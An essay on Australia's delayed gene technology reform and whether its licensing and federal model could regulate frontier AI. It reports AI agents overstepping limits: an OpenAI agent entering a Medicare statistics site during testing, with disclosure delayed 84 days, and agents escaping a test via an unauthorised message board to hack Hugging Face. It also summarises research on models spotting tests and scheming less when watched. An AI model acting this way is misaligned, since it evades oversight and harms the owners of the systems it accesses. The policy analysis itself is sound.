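The Department of Health's *The Third Review of the National Gene Technology Scheme* (2018) contains 27 recommendations. The reviewers wanted to keep the Act's purpose, the Agreement and the process trigger, and to leave benefits out of licensing decisions. According to the review's summary, they thought most of the recent problems came from the scheme's difficulty keeping pace with the technology, not from its basic design. Their main remedy was to match regulation more closely to risk.

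| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2017 | Ministers announce the Third Review |
| October 2018 | Ministers endorse the final report and commit to changing the law by 2023 |
| July 2021 | Ministers choose risk tiers as the new model |
| April 2023 | Ministers accept that they will miss the 2023 target and plan to introduce a bill in 2024 |
| September to November 2024 | The Commonwealth consults on a draft bill |
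| January 2026 | Consultation opens on the regulations that would go with the bill |
| June 2026 | The department publishes the results of that consultation, with the bill still unfinished |

The consultation on the regulations probably lasted eight weeks and closed on 1 March. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing gives the closing date as 1 March in one place and 1 May in another, but only the March date fits its description of an eight-week consultation.

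No bill had reached the Commonwealth Parliament by early December 2026, nearly nine and a half years after the review began. According to the National Gene Technology Scheme's website, drafters must still finish the bill, a committee of officials and then the ministers must endorse it, and the Commonwealth will then introduce it "subject to government priority and parliamentary processes". The regulations and the Regulator's new rules come after that.

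The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Additional Information and Stakeholder Questions* (2026) states that the Act, regulations and rules must all be in place for the new system to work, and that some states may need to go back to their parliaments. The proposal allows 12 months before the changes start. Even if the Commonwealth Parliament passed the bill early in 2027, a university would probably wait until 2028 for its first permit.

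Some of the problems are older than the Third Review. The Legislative and Governance Forum on Gene Technology's *Action Plan 2018–2023* (2018) lists three recommendations from the 2011 review that were still outstanding seven years later. One concerned the definition of a dealing, which left gaps in what the Act covers. Another concerned the Regulator's power to put conditions on products made from GMOs, and the third was to find a faster way of amending the gene technology laws.

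### What falling behind has meant

Where the scheme has fallen behind, it has mostly been by staying too strict about things that have turned out to be safe, rather than by missing new dangers. Its definition of gene technology is so broad that new methods come under the Act automatically, which is why the 2018 reviewers wanted to keep synthetic biology in scope and the process trigger in place. A wheat plant with one letter of DNA copied from a wild relative still needs a licence for a field trial, although the governments have agreed since 2021 that regulation should follow risk. This disadvantages breeders, researchers and anyone who would have used their products.

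The scheme has gaps as well. The Act still does not treat storing a GMO as a dealing in its own right, and the 2018 reviewers wanted clearer rules for gene drives. Neither gap has led to any reported harm. The reviewers also asked for the Act to make clear that a human being is not a GMO. That amendment would be short and hardly anyone would oppose it, but it is still pending with the rest of the package.

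The governments have changed the regulations much faster than the Act. The Regulator opened a technical review in October 2016 with a discussion paper that drew 740 submissions, consulted again from November 2017 to February 2018, and had amended regulations in April 2019, according to the Federal Register of Legislation. The process took two and a half years and settled the status of the simplest gene edits. Another set of minor changes followed in February 2025. The scheme can therefore correct technical details at a tolerable speed, but any policy change has to wait behind the bill.

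### Why the bill is late

The need for agreement among nine governments is an obvious possible cause of the delay. The Commonwealth may not introduce the bill until six of the nine approve it, and the ministers usually meet only about once a year. The 2018 reviewers warned that any change would have to be reflected in all the scheme's laws. But the ministers endorsed the report in 2018 and the model in 2021, and no government has publicly opposed either. Communiqués do not record votes, so a quiet objection could have held up the draft without the public knowing.

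Some changes have passed faster under the same voting rules. The emergency power became law about a year after the first review recommended it. Timbs and colleagues described that amendment, among others, as improvements "at the margin", whereas the present bill reorganises the whole system of permissions.

In April 2023 ministers themselves blamed complexity, citing the technical nature of the amendments and the amount of legal advice needed. This is plausible, because the reform replaces the part of the regulations that governs permissions and adds a layer of rules beneath it, though the explanation also avoids embarrassing anyone.

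Complexity does not seem to fully explain the delays, because a much simpler document was also slow to appear. In July 2021 ministers agreed that gene drives needed a clear policy, and they later planned to publish a guide in late 2023. The guide is not legislation, so it needed no parliamentary drafting or votes. Public consultation closed in March 2024, officials were still working on the guide at the end of 2025, and OGTR reported its publication in July 2026. The process took about five years, which suggests slow coordination or a lack of urgency.

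Most of the evidence is consistent with low political priority as the cause of the delay. Rebecca White, the Commonwealth minister responsible, is an assistant minister whose other duties include women, Indigenous health and aged care. No disaster has forced the subject onto the agenda, and the existing Act still works. The health department also ran much of the Commonwealth's pandemic response while officials were developing the new model, though ministers did not name the pandemic as a cause of the delay.

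Public controversy explains little. The 2026 consultation on the regulations drew only 50 submissions, most of them favourable, although the department had directly invited more than 700 subscribers. The 2016 consultation drew 740, but it asked how the law should treat gene editing, while the 2026 consultation took the policy as settled. Opponents of GM crops may have concluded that there was nothing left to influence. Still, there is no record of a campaign that could have stopped the bill. The disagreement that mattered was probably among experts, since the 2018 reviewers found sharp differences over how, or even whether, to change the Act's definitions.

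The most likely explanation for the delay is that the governments put nearly everything into one large bill that no senior minister urgently wanted. The need for federal agreement made it worse, since each new draft had to go back to officials from nine governments. A smaller bill with the uncontroversial changes could have passed years ago.

### Would one government have been quicker?

The Biosecurity Act, which covers risks such as imported pests, is a useful comparison because the Commonwealth can amend it without a vote of the states. A bill to make the biosecurity system more efficient entered the House of Representatives on 1 July 2026 and had passed by 15 September, according to OPAX's *Biosecurity Amendment (Improving Operational Efficiency) Bill 2026* (2026). A ban on life insurers using genetic test results took a little longer. The Senate sent that bill to a committee on 27 November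 2025, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Genetic Testing Protections in Life Insurance and Other Measures)* (2025). It passed on 1 April 2026 and applies to insurance decisions from October, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *Australia bans life insurance providers from using genetic data to restrict coverage* (2026).

These cases show that Parliament needs only a few months to pass a bill of ordinary size, but not how long officials worked on the bills beforehand, the stage where the gene technology bill is stuck. Both bills were also much narrower than the gene technology bill. The clearest difference is that once the gene technology bill passes, officials will also have to wait for some state parliaments to act or accept a period of mismatched laws.

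New Zealand's gene technology reform was delayed even though the country has no states. In July 2025 CropLife Australia warned in *New Zealand outpacing Australia in gene technology reform* (2025) that Australia, once a pioneer, risked falling behind its peers. New Zealand's bill then missed its deadline and stalled, and the NZ Herald suggested that it might lack a majority or need more drafting. The ACT Party supported the reform but wanted to remove the Māori committee.

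The European Union has now finished its reform, despite having 27 member governments and a far more bitter history with GM crops than Australia. The need for reform dates from a 2018 ruling by the EU's court, in the same year as Australia's review, and Davies (2026), in *EU passes gene editing regulation*, reported the adoption of the new law in June. Eight years is not fast, but Australia started at about the same time with nine governments and a much calmer public.

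Australia's food standards are perhaps the most informative comparison, because ministers from the same nine governments oversee them, along with New Zealand's. An agency wrote and approved new definitions of gene technology in food. In July 2025 the food ministers agreed not to ask for a review of them, according to Food Processing's *Australian Food Ministers meet to discuss food regulations*, and the definitions went into the food code. The ministers only had to refrain from objecting, whereas a change to the gene technology scheme needs the approval of six ministers. Where ministers are busy, this difference could matter more than the number of governments, although changing a food standard is easier than amending an Act.

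### Stability or uncertainty

Industry groups complain that the reform itself has become a burden. In February 2026 CropLife Australia counted more than eight and a half years, nine public consultations and numerous missed deadlines. It argued that companies planning long-term breeding programmes had held back investment because they could not tell what the rules would be. That claim is hard to check because projects that companies never began leave no record. AgForce, a Queensland farm group, made the same complaint in such similar words that the two hardly count as separate evidence. Grain Trade Australia (2026) was more satisfied and supported the changes in the draft bill.

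The opposite view is that people can rely on a scheme that changes slowly. No submission seems to praise the delay itself, so the argument rests on praise for the framework. Most of those consulted for the Third Review thought the scheme protected people and the environment effectively. BiotechDispatch's *AusBiotech responds to the third review of the National Gene Technology Scheme* reports that the biotechnology industry's association supported keeping both the Act and the Agreement. Even CropLife Australia's *Regulatory review provides certainty for industry* (2017) ranks the scheme among the most robust and independent, while welcoming a chance to modernise it. A company that applied for a field trial in 2025 faced much the same Act as one that applied in 2010, and the Regulator still decided on time.

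Some of this praise comes from interested parties. Officials from the nine governments ran the Third Review, so they were partly describing their own work when they called the scheme highly regarded. There is also little evidence that the scheme's stability won the public's trust, because market research for the review found that many people misunderstood what the scheme does.

Stability also helps only if people expect it to continue. Between 2007 and 2017, breeders could reasonably assume the Act would stay the same. Since 2018 they have known that it will change, but not when, or what will count as a "novel" organism. A quick reform or a firm decision to leave the Act alone would have given them more certainty than eight years of consultation.

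The draft bill is meant to prevent another wait like this one by letting the Regulator adjust technical matters through rules. CropLife objects that this leaves too much undecided, and it wants the main exemptions written into the regulations, where they would be harder to change. Its two complaints conflict, because if the governments fix the details in regulations, companies get certainty but the next new technique must wait for six votes.

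## Would the licensing system work for frontier AI?

Governments have been slow to change the gene technology laws, but the Regulator has kept deciding applications on time, and some lawyers want Australia to copy this licensing work for AI. *Australia has led the way regulating gene technology for over 20 years* (Powles and Yusoff, 2024) gives three reasons for the Regulator's success. The office has one mission, to protect people and the environment, and no duty to promote an industry. Expert committees inform its decisions, which helps insulate them from politicians and lobbyists. The public also has a say before a release. Powles and Yusoff found none of this in the AI rules the government was then proposing, under which developers would judge for themselves whether a system was high-risk and then vouch for their own safety processes.

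A year later, Yusoff developed the comparison at length in *Regulating High-Risk Technologies*, an article about AI in health, such as software that helps diagnose disease or predicts which patients will return to hospital. It compares the Gene Technology Act with the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. Yusoff concludes that the Australian Act has a central expert office assess risk, while the European one leaves most of the assessment to the companies that sell the systems.

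The Regulator does not individually assess most dealings. Yusoff writes that researchers must seek its approval for every one, which makes the scheme sound stricter than it is.

Frontier models are also a harder case than most of Yusoff's examples. A program that predicts hospital readmissions has one job, a known group of patients and results that anyone can check within weeks, so it is a bit like a field trial of a named crop. A general-purpose model has no fixed job. For the argument to reach frontier AI, four things have to be true:

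- The risks are enough like those of GMOs to need the same kind of control.
- The law can define what needs a licence.
- A regulator can assess it before release.
- Licensing did not stop innovation in gene technology, so it need not do so in AI.

### Are the risks alike?

Frontier AI does resemble gene technology. Nobody can fully predict a new model's behaviour from how it was trained, or a new virus's behaviour from how it was built. Published weights, like seed distributed to farmers, cannot be recalled. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed weak safeguards for irreversible release among ten gaps in the UK's AI safety rules. They also warned that open-weight models from Chinese developers are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control after release.

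AI models can cause harm in two ways that assessors of modified canola have never had to plan for. Canola causes harm through a physical chain of events that assessors can write down and interrupt, such as pollen producing a hybrid that becomes a weed. A model can cause harm because a person asks it to, and that person will look for a way around the developer's precautions. A model working as an agent can also cause harm during a long task by taking steps that nobody asked it to take.

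The list of harms is also longer for AI. Yusoff includes discrimination, worse health inequality and unaccountable decisions as well as threats to human existence, while the Regulator can consider only health, safety and the environment. Powles and Yusoff admire the Regulator's single mission, which depends on this narrow scope. An AI regulator could keep an equally narrow scope by dealing only with severe harms, such as attacks on computer systems or help with weapons, but it would then leave out much of what Yusoff's article is about.

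The analogy with gene technology is weakest for models that developers keep on their own servers. A developer can withdraw such a model in an afternoon, but a seed company cannot withdraw a crop that quickly. The analogy therefore best supports licensing published weights and regulating models that might act outside their developer's control.

### What would count as a dealing?

A gene technology licence covers particular dealings, so an AI licence would need its own list of dealings. The obvious candidates are training a model, using it inside the company, selling access to it and publishing its weights. A law that covered only sale and publication would be simpler, but it would not have covered the incident that led Australia to plan an AI safety law.

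On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures from Australia's national health insurance scheme. The agent was on a test run, researching public spending on medicines, according to *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (Mitchell, 2026). OpenAI said the agent had reached aggregate statistics and file names, and that there was no sign it had seen anyone's personal details. CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster, reported that the breach happened while OpenAI was training the model. Either way, OpenAI had not released the model. The department responsible for the website learned of the breach 84 days later, from an email on 10 September, as the journalist Lexie White reported in *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach*.

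In a similar case in July, several OpenAI agents got past the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and data. The chair of the British Parliament's science committee described the incident in a letter to the AI minister and asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

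Gene technology law covers laboratory work as well as releases because organisms can escape. By the same reasoning, an AI scheme should cover training and internal testing. But developers run many experiments, and most endanger nobody. The gene technology scheme handles this by publishing lists of exempt and low-risk work. Powles and Yusoff rely on those lists to answer the objection that AI is already "out of the bag", with too many everyday uses to regulate. They point out that the methods of molecular biology are also widely available and that the Regulator copes with them.

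An exempt list would work well for ordinary AI, since a government could already put spam filters on it. It would work less well for frontier models. The same model can write a wedding speech and find security flaws in a bank's software, so its developer cannot get an exemption for the harmless uses and a licence for the rest.

### Computing power or capability?

The law would also need a test for which models it covers. Computing power is the easiest to measure. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if the developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. Suppose a developer books 100,000 chips for 90 days and each performs 10^15 useful operations a second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is about 7.8 × 10^26 operations, or 78 times the European threshold. The developer can calculate this before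 training starts.

A computing threshold is a process trigger because it depends on how the developer made the model. It shares the main advantage of the gene technology trigger, which is that a developer can tell at the start whether the rule applies. It also shares the disadvantage of becoming a worse guide to danger over time, because as methods improve, developers need less computing power to reach the same ability. If the amount needed fell to a third of its previous level each year, then after four years a developer could match this model with about 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold, and would not need a licence.

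A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers. This technique, called distillation, gives the small model some of the large one's abilities with far less computing. Under the Gene Technology Act, an organism that inherits an alteration is itself a GMO. A computing threshold has no similar rule for distilled models unless the drafters add one.

A product trigger would depend on what the model can do, such as break into a well-defended network. This is closer to what people fear, but a developer learns a model's abilities by testing it after training, and the training itself might have needed a licence. It would probably be better to use computing power to decide whether a developer has to apply, and tests of the trained model to decide how strict the conditions are. The gene technology scheme already combines method and traits in roughly this way.

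Someone would have to keep lowering the threshold, though, and the scheme's record of updating its rules is not encouraging. The technical review that settled the status of the simplest gene edits took two and a half years. At the assumed rate of progress, the computing power needed for a given ability would fall to about a sixteenth in that time.

### One model from training to release

Suppose the developer of that hypothetical model had to take it through the gene technology steps. The table gives the nearest AI equivalent of each step.

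| Gene technology | Frontier model | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Parent organism | The developer's previous model | Good for small updates, poor for a leap in ability |
| Certified containment | Test environment cut off from the internet, and secure storage for the weights | Partial, since agents have got out |
| Institutional Biosafety Committee | Company safety team with outside members | Poor until governments list low-risk work |
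| Limited field trial | Access for a few monitored customers | Good |
| Commercial release | Open sale of access, or published weights | Good for sale, poor for publication |
| Licence conditions | Monitoring, limits on use, reporting | Good while the developer holds the weights |
| Cancellation | Switching off access | Impossible after publication |

The developer first applies for something like a contained licence to train the model and test it internally. The regulator considers whether the applicant is suitable to hold the licence, and a company that had taken 84 days to report a breach might struggle to show that it is. Assessors cannot test the model before it is trained, so they have to predict its abilities from its size and from the previous model.

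That earlier model takes the place of the parent organism, and the assessors count only the risk that the new model adds. This works well for a minor update, as it does for a new variety of canola. But risk can build up over a series of small steps without looking large at any one of them, as with the shifting baseline for GM cotton. A fixed baseline would avoid this. For instance, the assessors could ask how much more harm a person could do with the model than with a search engine alone.

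Containment is harder to copy. An inspector can check the airlock of a high-containment laboratory, and the virus inside cannot look for flaws in it. A model's containment is largely software, which a model that is good at finding flaws may be able to defeat. Keeping the computers off the internet is safer, but to learn how an agent behaves online, a developer has to give it internet access at some point or build a realistic imitation of the internet. The Medicare agent, for example, was doing ordinary research on real websites.

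The Regulator also certifies buildings in Australia, but most frontier developers train their models elsewhere. The government would like some of that training to move to Australia, and *Getting it right* (2026), a consultation paper from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, proposes conditions for companies that train models in Australian data centres. If developers came, inspectors could visit their facilities. Anna-Maria Arabia, who heads the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, thinks a safety regulator will be effective only if Australia joins the frontier supply chain (So, 2026, *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*). But a government that is trying to attract developers has a reason to regulate them leniently, and Powles and Yusoff wanted to keep this mixed motive out of the regulator's mission.

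Twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks in 2025, though implementation could be mixed, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), the Australian edition of an update to the International AI Safety Report. The resemblance between these frameworks and biosafety committees is fairly superficial. A biosafety committee must have at least one member from outside the organisation, and it can only match a project against a list that governments wrote. A company writes its own safety framework, including the level of danger at which it will act.

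After training, the developer might apply for a limited release to a few hundred customers, with records of how they use the model. This would be a sensible equivalent of the field trial, and some developers already release models in stages. If the trial went well, the developer could apply for open sale, with conditions on monitoring, security and the reporting of new risks. It could meet all these conditions for as long as it held the weights, and the regulator could cancel the licence if it breached them.

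Publishing the weights would end that control, because conditions on the developer do not bind a stranger who downloads the file and removes the safety training. A regulator who had to be satisfied that the risks were manageable could therefore approve publication only if the model was fairly harmless whoever used it. But if a foreign company had already published an equally capable model, comparison with that parent would show little added risk, and the assessors might have to approve publication. The case for requiring a licence is strongest for publication, although one country's licence would achieve least there.

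### A year to assess, a few months to replace

Under the Regulator's deadlines, an AI developer would wait up to 90 working days for a contained licence, 150 for a limited release and 255 for open sale. Going through these stages in turn would take up to 495 working days, or 99 weeks, not counting pauses for missing information.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 18 weeks (90 working days) after GPT-5. If the assessment of GPT-5 had begun on its release date and taken the full time allowed by the shortest of the three limits, it would have finished as GPT-5.2 came out. Under the limit for a commercial release, it would have finished in the summer of 2026.

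Supporters of licensing can fairly reply that a regulator need not start again for each version. A gene technology licence can cover a class of people or dealings, and the proposed GMO permits would apply standard conditions to familiar kinds of work. An AI regulator could license a model family within stated limits and require a new assessment only when tests showed a large jump in some dangerous ability. Each developer might then need only one or two full assessments a year, which a well-staffed office could probably complete in weeks instead of months. The developer and the regulator would argue about what counts as a large jump, but the dispute would at least be about the model's dangerous abilities, as it should be.

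The gene technology scheme treats speed as a reason for caution in some cases. Under the proposed reforms, the Regulator would have 400 working days to assess an organism with a gene drive, because it could spread through a wild population. If published model weights are the nearest AI equivalent, a faithful copy of the scheme would give the regulator longer to assess them, and the industry would have moved on to newer models well before the assessment ended.

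### How reliable are tests before release?

A shorter deadline helps only if the assessors can find out what they need to know. Gene technology assessors have long experience with the parent plant, and the plant grows the same way whether or not anyone is watching the trial. Assessors of a frontier model may have no comparable experience to draw on, and the model may behave differently when it is being tested.

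In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, trained two models to stop taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. In one model, the share of tests with a covert action fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models' written reasoning often showed that they suspected a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning to strengthen or weaken the suspicion, the models took fewer covert actions the more they suspected a test. The team could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising the test.

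The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 found that models were more often distinguishing tests from real use and exploiting loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. The incidents of June and July show that testing itself can also be unsafe.

A regulator can still act on a test that shows a model breaking into a protected network, but a clean result is harder to interpret. Gene technology assessors don't know everything about a new organism either, so they keep it contained until they have learned more. An AI regulator could similarly start with a small release and monitor it closely.

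The licensing test may be the bigger obstacle. The Regulator must be satisfied that the risks can be managed, which is rarely hard with a crop, but an honest assessor of a frontier model might never be satisfied. An AI regulator would then have to refuse nearly every licence or lower the standard without admitting it, and political pressure would push it towards the latter. A better law would specify how much evidence is enough for each kind of danger, which the Gene Technology Act never had to do.

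The two fields also differ in who has the expertise. The Regulator's technical committee draws on scientists at universities and hospitals, whereas AI companies know their own models best. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, the government's inquiry into the Medicare breach, acknowledges this and adds that even the developers don't know the full extent of the risks. Australia's AI Safety Institute has begun testing frontier systems, according to the Attorney-General's Department.

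### Did licensing leave innovation alone?

Powles and Yusoff argue that regulating a promising technology until it has a record of harmless use saves innovation rather than stopping it, because people accept a technology when they trust whoever checks it. The British committee similarly claims that AI will not spread through the economy if the public does not trust it.

The gene technology record is compatible with this argument, but there is no Australia without GMO licensing to compare it with. Many people misunderstand the scheme, so the public's trust may also owe less to the Regulator than the argument supposes. The record does show that strict licensing can coexist with a steady flow of new products when the regulator approves nearly all of them and they stay on the market for years.

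Frontier AI does not meet the second condition. A GM canola that reached the market a year late still had decades of sales ahead of it, but a year's delay could outlast the commercial life of an AI model. "A history of non-damaging use" is also a demanding standard, judging by the scheme's practice, because glyphosate-tolerant canola spent more than 20 years under licence before it reached the GMO Register.

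Estimates of AI's benefits are not much help in judging what Australia would lose through licensing. In 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic policy adviser, put the gain from AI at $116 billion over ten years and urged the government to introduce AI-specific regulation only as a last resort, according to Information Age's *AI laws should be a last resort*. The Tech Council, an industry body, had estimated that generative AI alone could add $45 billion to $115 billion a year by 2030, as AMTIL's *The Federal Government is introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) reported. On an annual basis, the top of that range is nearly ten times the Commission's figure. Both estimates also count all the benefits of the technology, most of which people could get from models already on sale. Licensing would delay only the newest models, so the loss must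 be a fraction of either figure, though probably not a trivial one in fields such as medicine.

Licensing would also burden some developers more than others. A licence fee and a year of paperwork would add little to the cost of a frontier training run, but they might keep out a smaller developer or lead an American company to release its models in Australia last.

### Europe's duties and Amodei's proposal

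The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models instead of requiring licences. Every provider must document its model, give information to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training material. A provider whose model passes the computing threshold must also notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce any serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

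These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A provider can start selling the same day it completes its own assessment, without waiting for permission. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it probably would not have covered an unreleased prototype like the Medicare agent. The gene technology scheme is clearly stronger here because it was designed around work that has not left the laboratory.

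The proposal closest to a licence comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, outlines legislation for frontier companies that would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

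The power to block training would apply at the same stage as a contained licence, but with the opposite default. Under the Gene Technology Act, work cannot start until the Regulator approves it. Under Amodei's proposal, training goes ahead unless the government steps in, so a slow or badly staffed office would let through work that a slow licensing office would delay. The waiting period partly makes up for this because it applies whether or not the government acts. At 60 to 90 days, it is shorter than the Regulator's shortest deadline of about 126 calendar days. The waiting period also covers use inside the company, which European law largely leaves unregulated. Amodei runs a company that can afford to comply with the rules and would gain if rivals could not. This does not make his outline wrong, but it does mean the outline needs as much scrutiny as an applicant's data.

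### Australia's route from guardrails to a regulator

Australia's policy has changed direction twice in two years. In September 2024 the government published a proposals paper with a definition of high-risk AI, ten mandatory guardrails and three options for legislating them. A month later, Powles and Yusoff objected that these rules amounted to self-regulation. The Productivity Commission then objected that they went too far and asked the government to pause work on them.

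The government dropped the proposal after two and a half years of consultation, and ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, complained that it gave almost no explanation. The National AI Plan of December 2025 contained no dedicated AI law. Its safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, relied on existing laws and regulators. The new AI Safety Institute would test systems and advise those regulators.

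Policy turned back towards legislation in July 2026, after the breach but before the government knew of it. The Prime Minister's *AI in Australia's interests* announced national standards for AI, though its detailed commitments mostly concerned data centres and copyright. The law firm White & Case, in its *Australian AI Update*, read the announcement as a move from voluntary to mandatory rules, with a new Office of AI and legislation likely early in 2027. On 20 August Parliament set up a joint committee on AI (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, *From patchwork to playbook*, 2026).

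The September disclosure seems to have changed what the law would cover more than whether there would be one. Lexie White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the parliamentary committee and described new internal controls on rogue agents. The government's rapid review found that the company was constructive after coming forward, but that the timing and method of its first disclosure were inadequate. Officials had also been slow to see the wider importance of the breach because their procedures were designed for malicious hackers. "Incidents of this nature were warnings months ago and are a reality now," the reviewers wrote. They recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of both misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents.

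The government accepted every recommendation, including possible changes to criminal law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). It was still unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. The six obligations that Albanese announced on 10 November, as So lists them, are these:

| Obligation on frontier AI companies | Kind of rule |
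|---|---|
| Keep security controls at every stage of development and deployment | Operating standard |
| Identify and reduce major risks from their models | Operating standard |
| Notify the government of incidents | Duty to report |
| Allow independent assessment of models | Duty to be tested |
| Publish and maintain a safety and security framework | Duty to disclose |
| Adapt as standards and rules change | Operating standard |

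None of the six is a licence. A company would not need anyone's approval to train a model or put it on sale. Powles and Yusoff complained in 2024 that the guardrails offered "no oversight, no consequences, no refusal, no redress". The new plan provides oversight and penalties, but the government has so far announced no power to stop a release.

For an incident like the Medicare breach, a reporting requirement matters more than a licensing requirement. Australian licensing would have prevented the breach only if it had covered a test that OpenAI was running for its own purposes, probably in another country. A reporting deadline could have cut the 84-day delay to a few days, and would have let officials check other websites while the evidence was recent.

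The plan also resembles accreditation, a part of the gene technology scheme that Powles and Yusoff hardly discuss. The standards would apply to all frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia, so, like accreditation, they attach to the company rather than to each model. If the bill keeps that wording, it could cover a prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell in Australia, because OpenAI does business there.

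The duty to allow independent assessment works like an inspection if assessors see a model only after its release. It would effectively become a licensing requirement if a company had to wait for the results before offering the model in Australia and the regulator could act on a bad result.

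## Would the federal arrangements work for AI?

The obligations the Prime Minister announced in November would come from one Commonwealth law and one Commonwealth regulator. Regulating gene technology required nine governments because the Commonwealth Act could not bind everyone who might modify an organism. A frontier AI law would need to bind far fewer parties, nearly all of them companies, so the Commonwealth may not need matching state laws.

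### What the Commonwealth can do alone

The Constitution lets the Commonwealth Parliament make laws about foreign corporations, and about trading and financial corporations formed in Australia. In the Work Choices case of 2006, five of the seven High Court judges read this power broadly and upheld a national workplace law that rested mainly on it. Parliament can therefore regulate how a corporation treats its staff as well as how it trades. Requiring OpenAI to test its models and report breaches should be easier to justify under this power, because testing and security are part of the company's main business. According to The Straits Times, the government's safeguards would bind AI companies operating in Australia, which also suits a power over corporations.

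Parliament also has power over "postal, telegraphic, telephonic, and other like services". The High Court has long treated broadcasting as a like service, and the Commonwealth's online safety laws rest on the assumption that the internet is one too. The power applies regardless of who supplies the service, so it would cover a partnership or a sole trader selling access to a model online. It did not help with regulating genetically modified canola, which does not involve a communications service.

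The external affairs power supports laws that carry out treaties, as the High Court confirmed in 1983 when the Commonwealth stopped Tasmania from building a dam in a World Heritage area. It also supports laws about people and events outside Australia, which would help because developers train most frontier models abroad. Parliament could therefore require a report on a test in California that gained access to an Australian website. However, a foreign company with no Australian office or assets could ignore a fine, even if the states passed matching laws.

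### The people a Commonwealth law would miss

State universities were one of the gaps that state law filled for gene technology, but this gap hardly matters for AI. In 2001 the Federal Court's appeal bench held that the University of Western Australia was a trading corporation because it did so much business, and a court would probably take the same view of other large universities. Universities also cannot afford frontier training. The hypothetical developer described earlier used 100,000 chips for 90 days. A university with 100 of the same chips would need almost 250 years to do as much computing, and more than three years to reach the European threshold.

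The Commonwealth would find it harder to regulate state agencies than companies, because a police force or an education department is not a trading corporation. When an agency buys access to a frontier model, the Commonwealth can regulate the seller, which deals with most of the danger in the model itself but not with how the agency uses it. If a state police force downloaded a published model and trained it on old case files to predict who will reoffend, a Commonwealth law might cover any part of this that runs over the internet. But the High Court protects the states from Commonwealth laws that interfere with their capacity to govern. A rule that applied equally to companies and agencies would probably be valid, but one about which software state police may use could well be held invalid.

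The remaining gap is individuals working alone. Someone in Hobart could download a published model, spend a week at home removing its safety training, and then use it without an internet connection. The Commonwealth can regulate the download, and it could regulate the upload if the person shared the altered version. What the person does in between has no obvious link to a Commonwealth power, although Parliament might argue that it must control that activity to control the download. The sole trader with the modified yeast was in the same position, but a model without safety training could do harm that the yeast could not.

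A state law could cover the week at home, but it would do little in practice because no inspector would know what happened. The police would find out only if the person used the model to commit another crime, such as computer hacking, which is already an offence.

If governments wanted to close these gaps anyway, a referral would be the easiest way. Each willing state could refer the exact text of a few sections on individuals and state agencies to the Commonwealth, which would enact them. If a state refused, a small gap would remain in that state, but the main law would still bind every company in the country. By contrast, if New South Wales or Victoria had refused to refer company law in 2001, a large part of the economy would have been outside the national Act.

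The states also already regulate AI through general laws. Since 2011 every state and territory has applied the Australian Consumer Law as its own. It covers anyone in business who misleads customers, including a sole trader selling a chatbot. Drafters have known for some time that more specific laws might follow. Guzyal Hill raised the subject in *National Uniform Legislation and AI* (2023), at a conference of legislative drafters in Sydney three years before the Medicare breach.

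### Tasmania bans a model

Suppose an American company sells a new AI model over the internet. The Tasmanian Parliament decides the model is bad for the state and makes it an offence to supply or use it there. Tasmania has the power to pass such a law, just as it had the power to ban GM crops.

The company might first rely on section 92 of the Constitution, which makes trade between the states free. In a leading case on that section, Betfair ran an internet betting exchange from Hobart under a Tasmanian licence, and Western Australia made it an offence to bet through such an exchange. In 2008 the High Court held that the ban could not apply to Betfair, because it protected Western Australia's own betting businesses from an interstate competitor. Tasmania has no frontier developer to protect, so its ban on the model would probably survive, at least if it treated every supplier alike.

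A conflict with Commonwealth law is a bigger threat to the ban. If the new AI law regulated the safety of frontier models and did not mention state laws, the company could argue that Parliament meant its rules to be the only ones. Section 16 of the Gene Technology Act largely avoids that argument by letting state laws operate alongside the Act. An AI law would need a similar clause to leave room for state bans, and the Commonwealth could prevent them with one sentence excluding state laws.

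Even a valid ban would be very hard to enforce. An inspector can visit a field of crops, but the model would run on servers in another state or country. The developer could turn away customers with Tasmanian billing addresses and block internet connections that appeared to come from the island. But a business in Burnie may connect through its head office in Melbourne, and a teenager in Hobart can use a VPN to appear to be in Sydney. An accountant in Launceston may use tax software that calls the model without naming it. If the developer had published the model's weights, it could not stop people from running their own copies.

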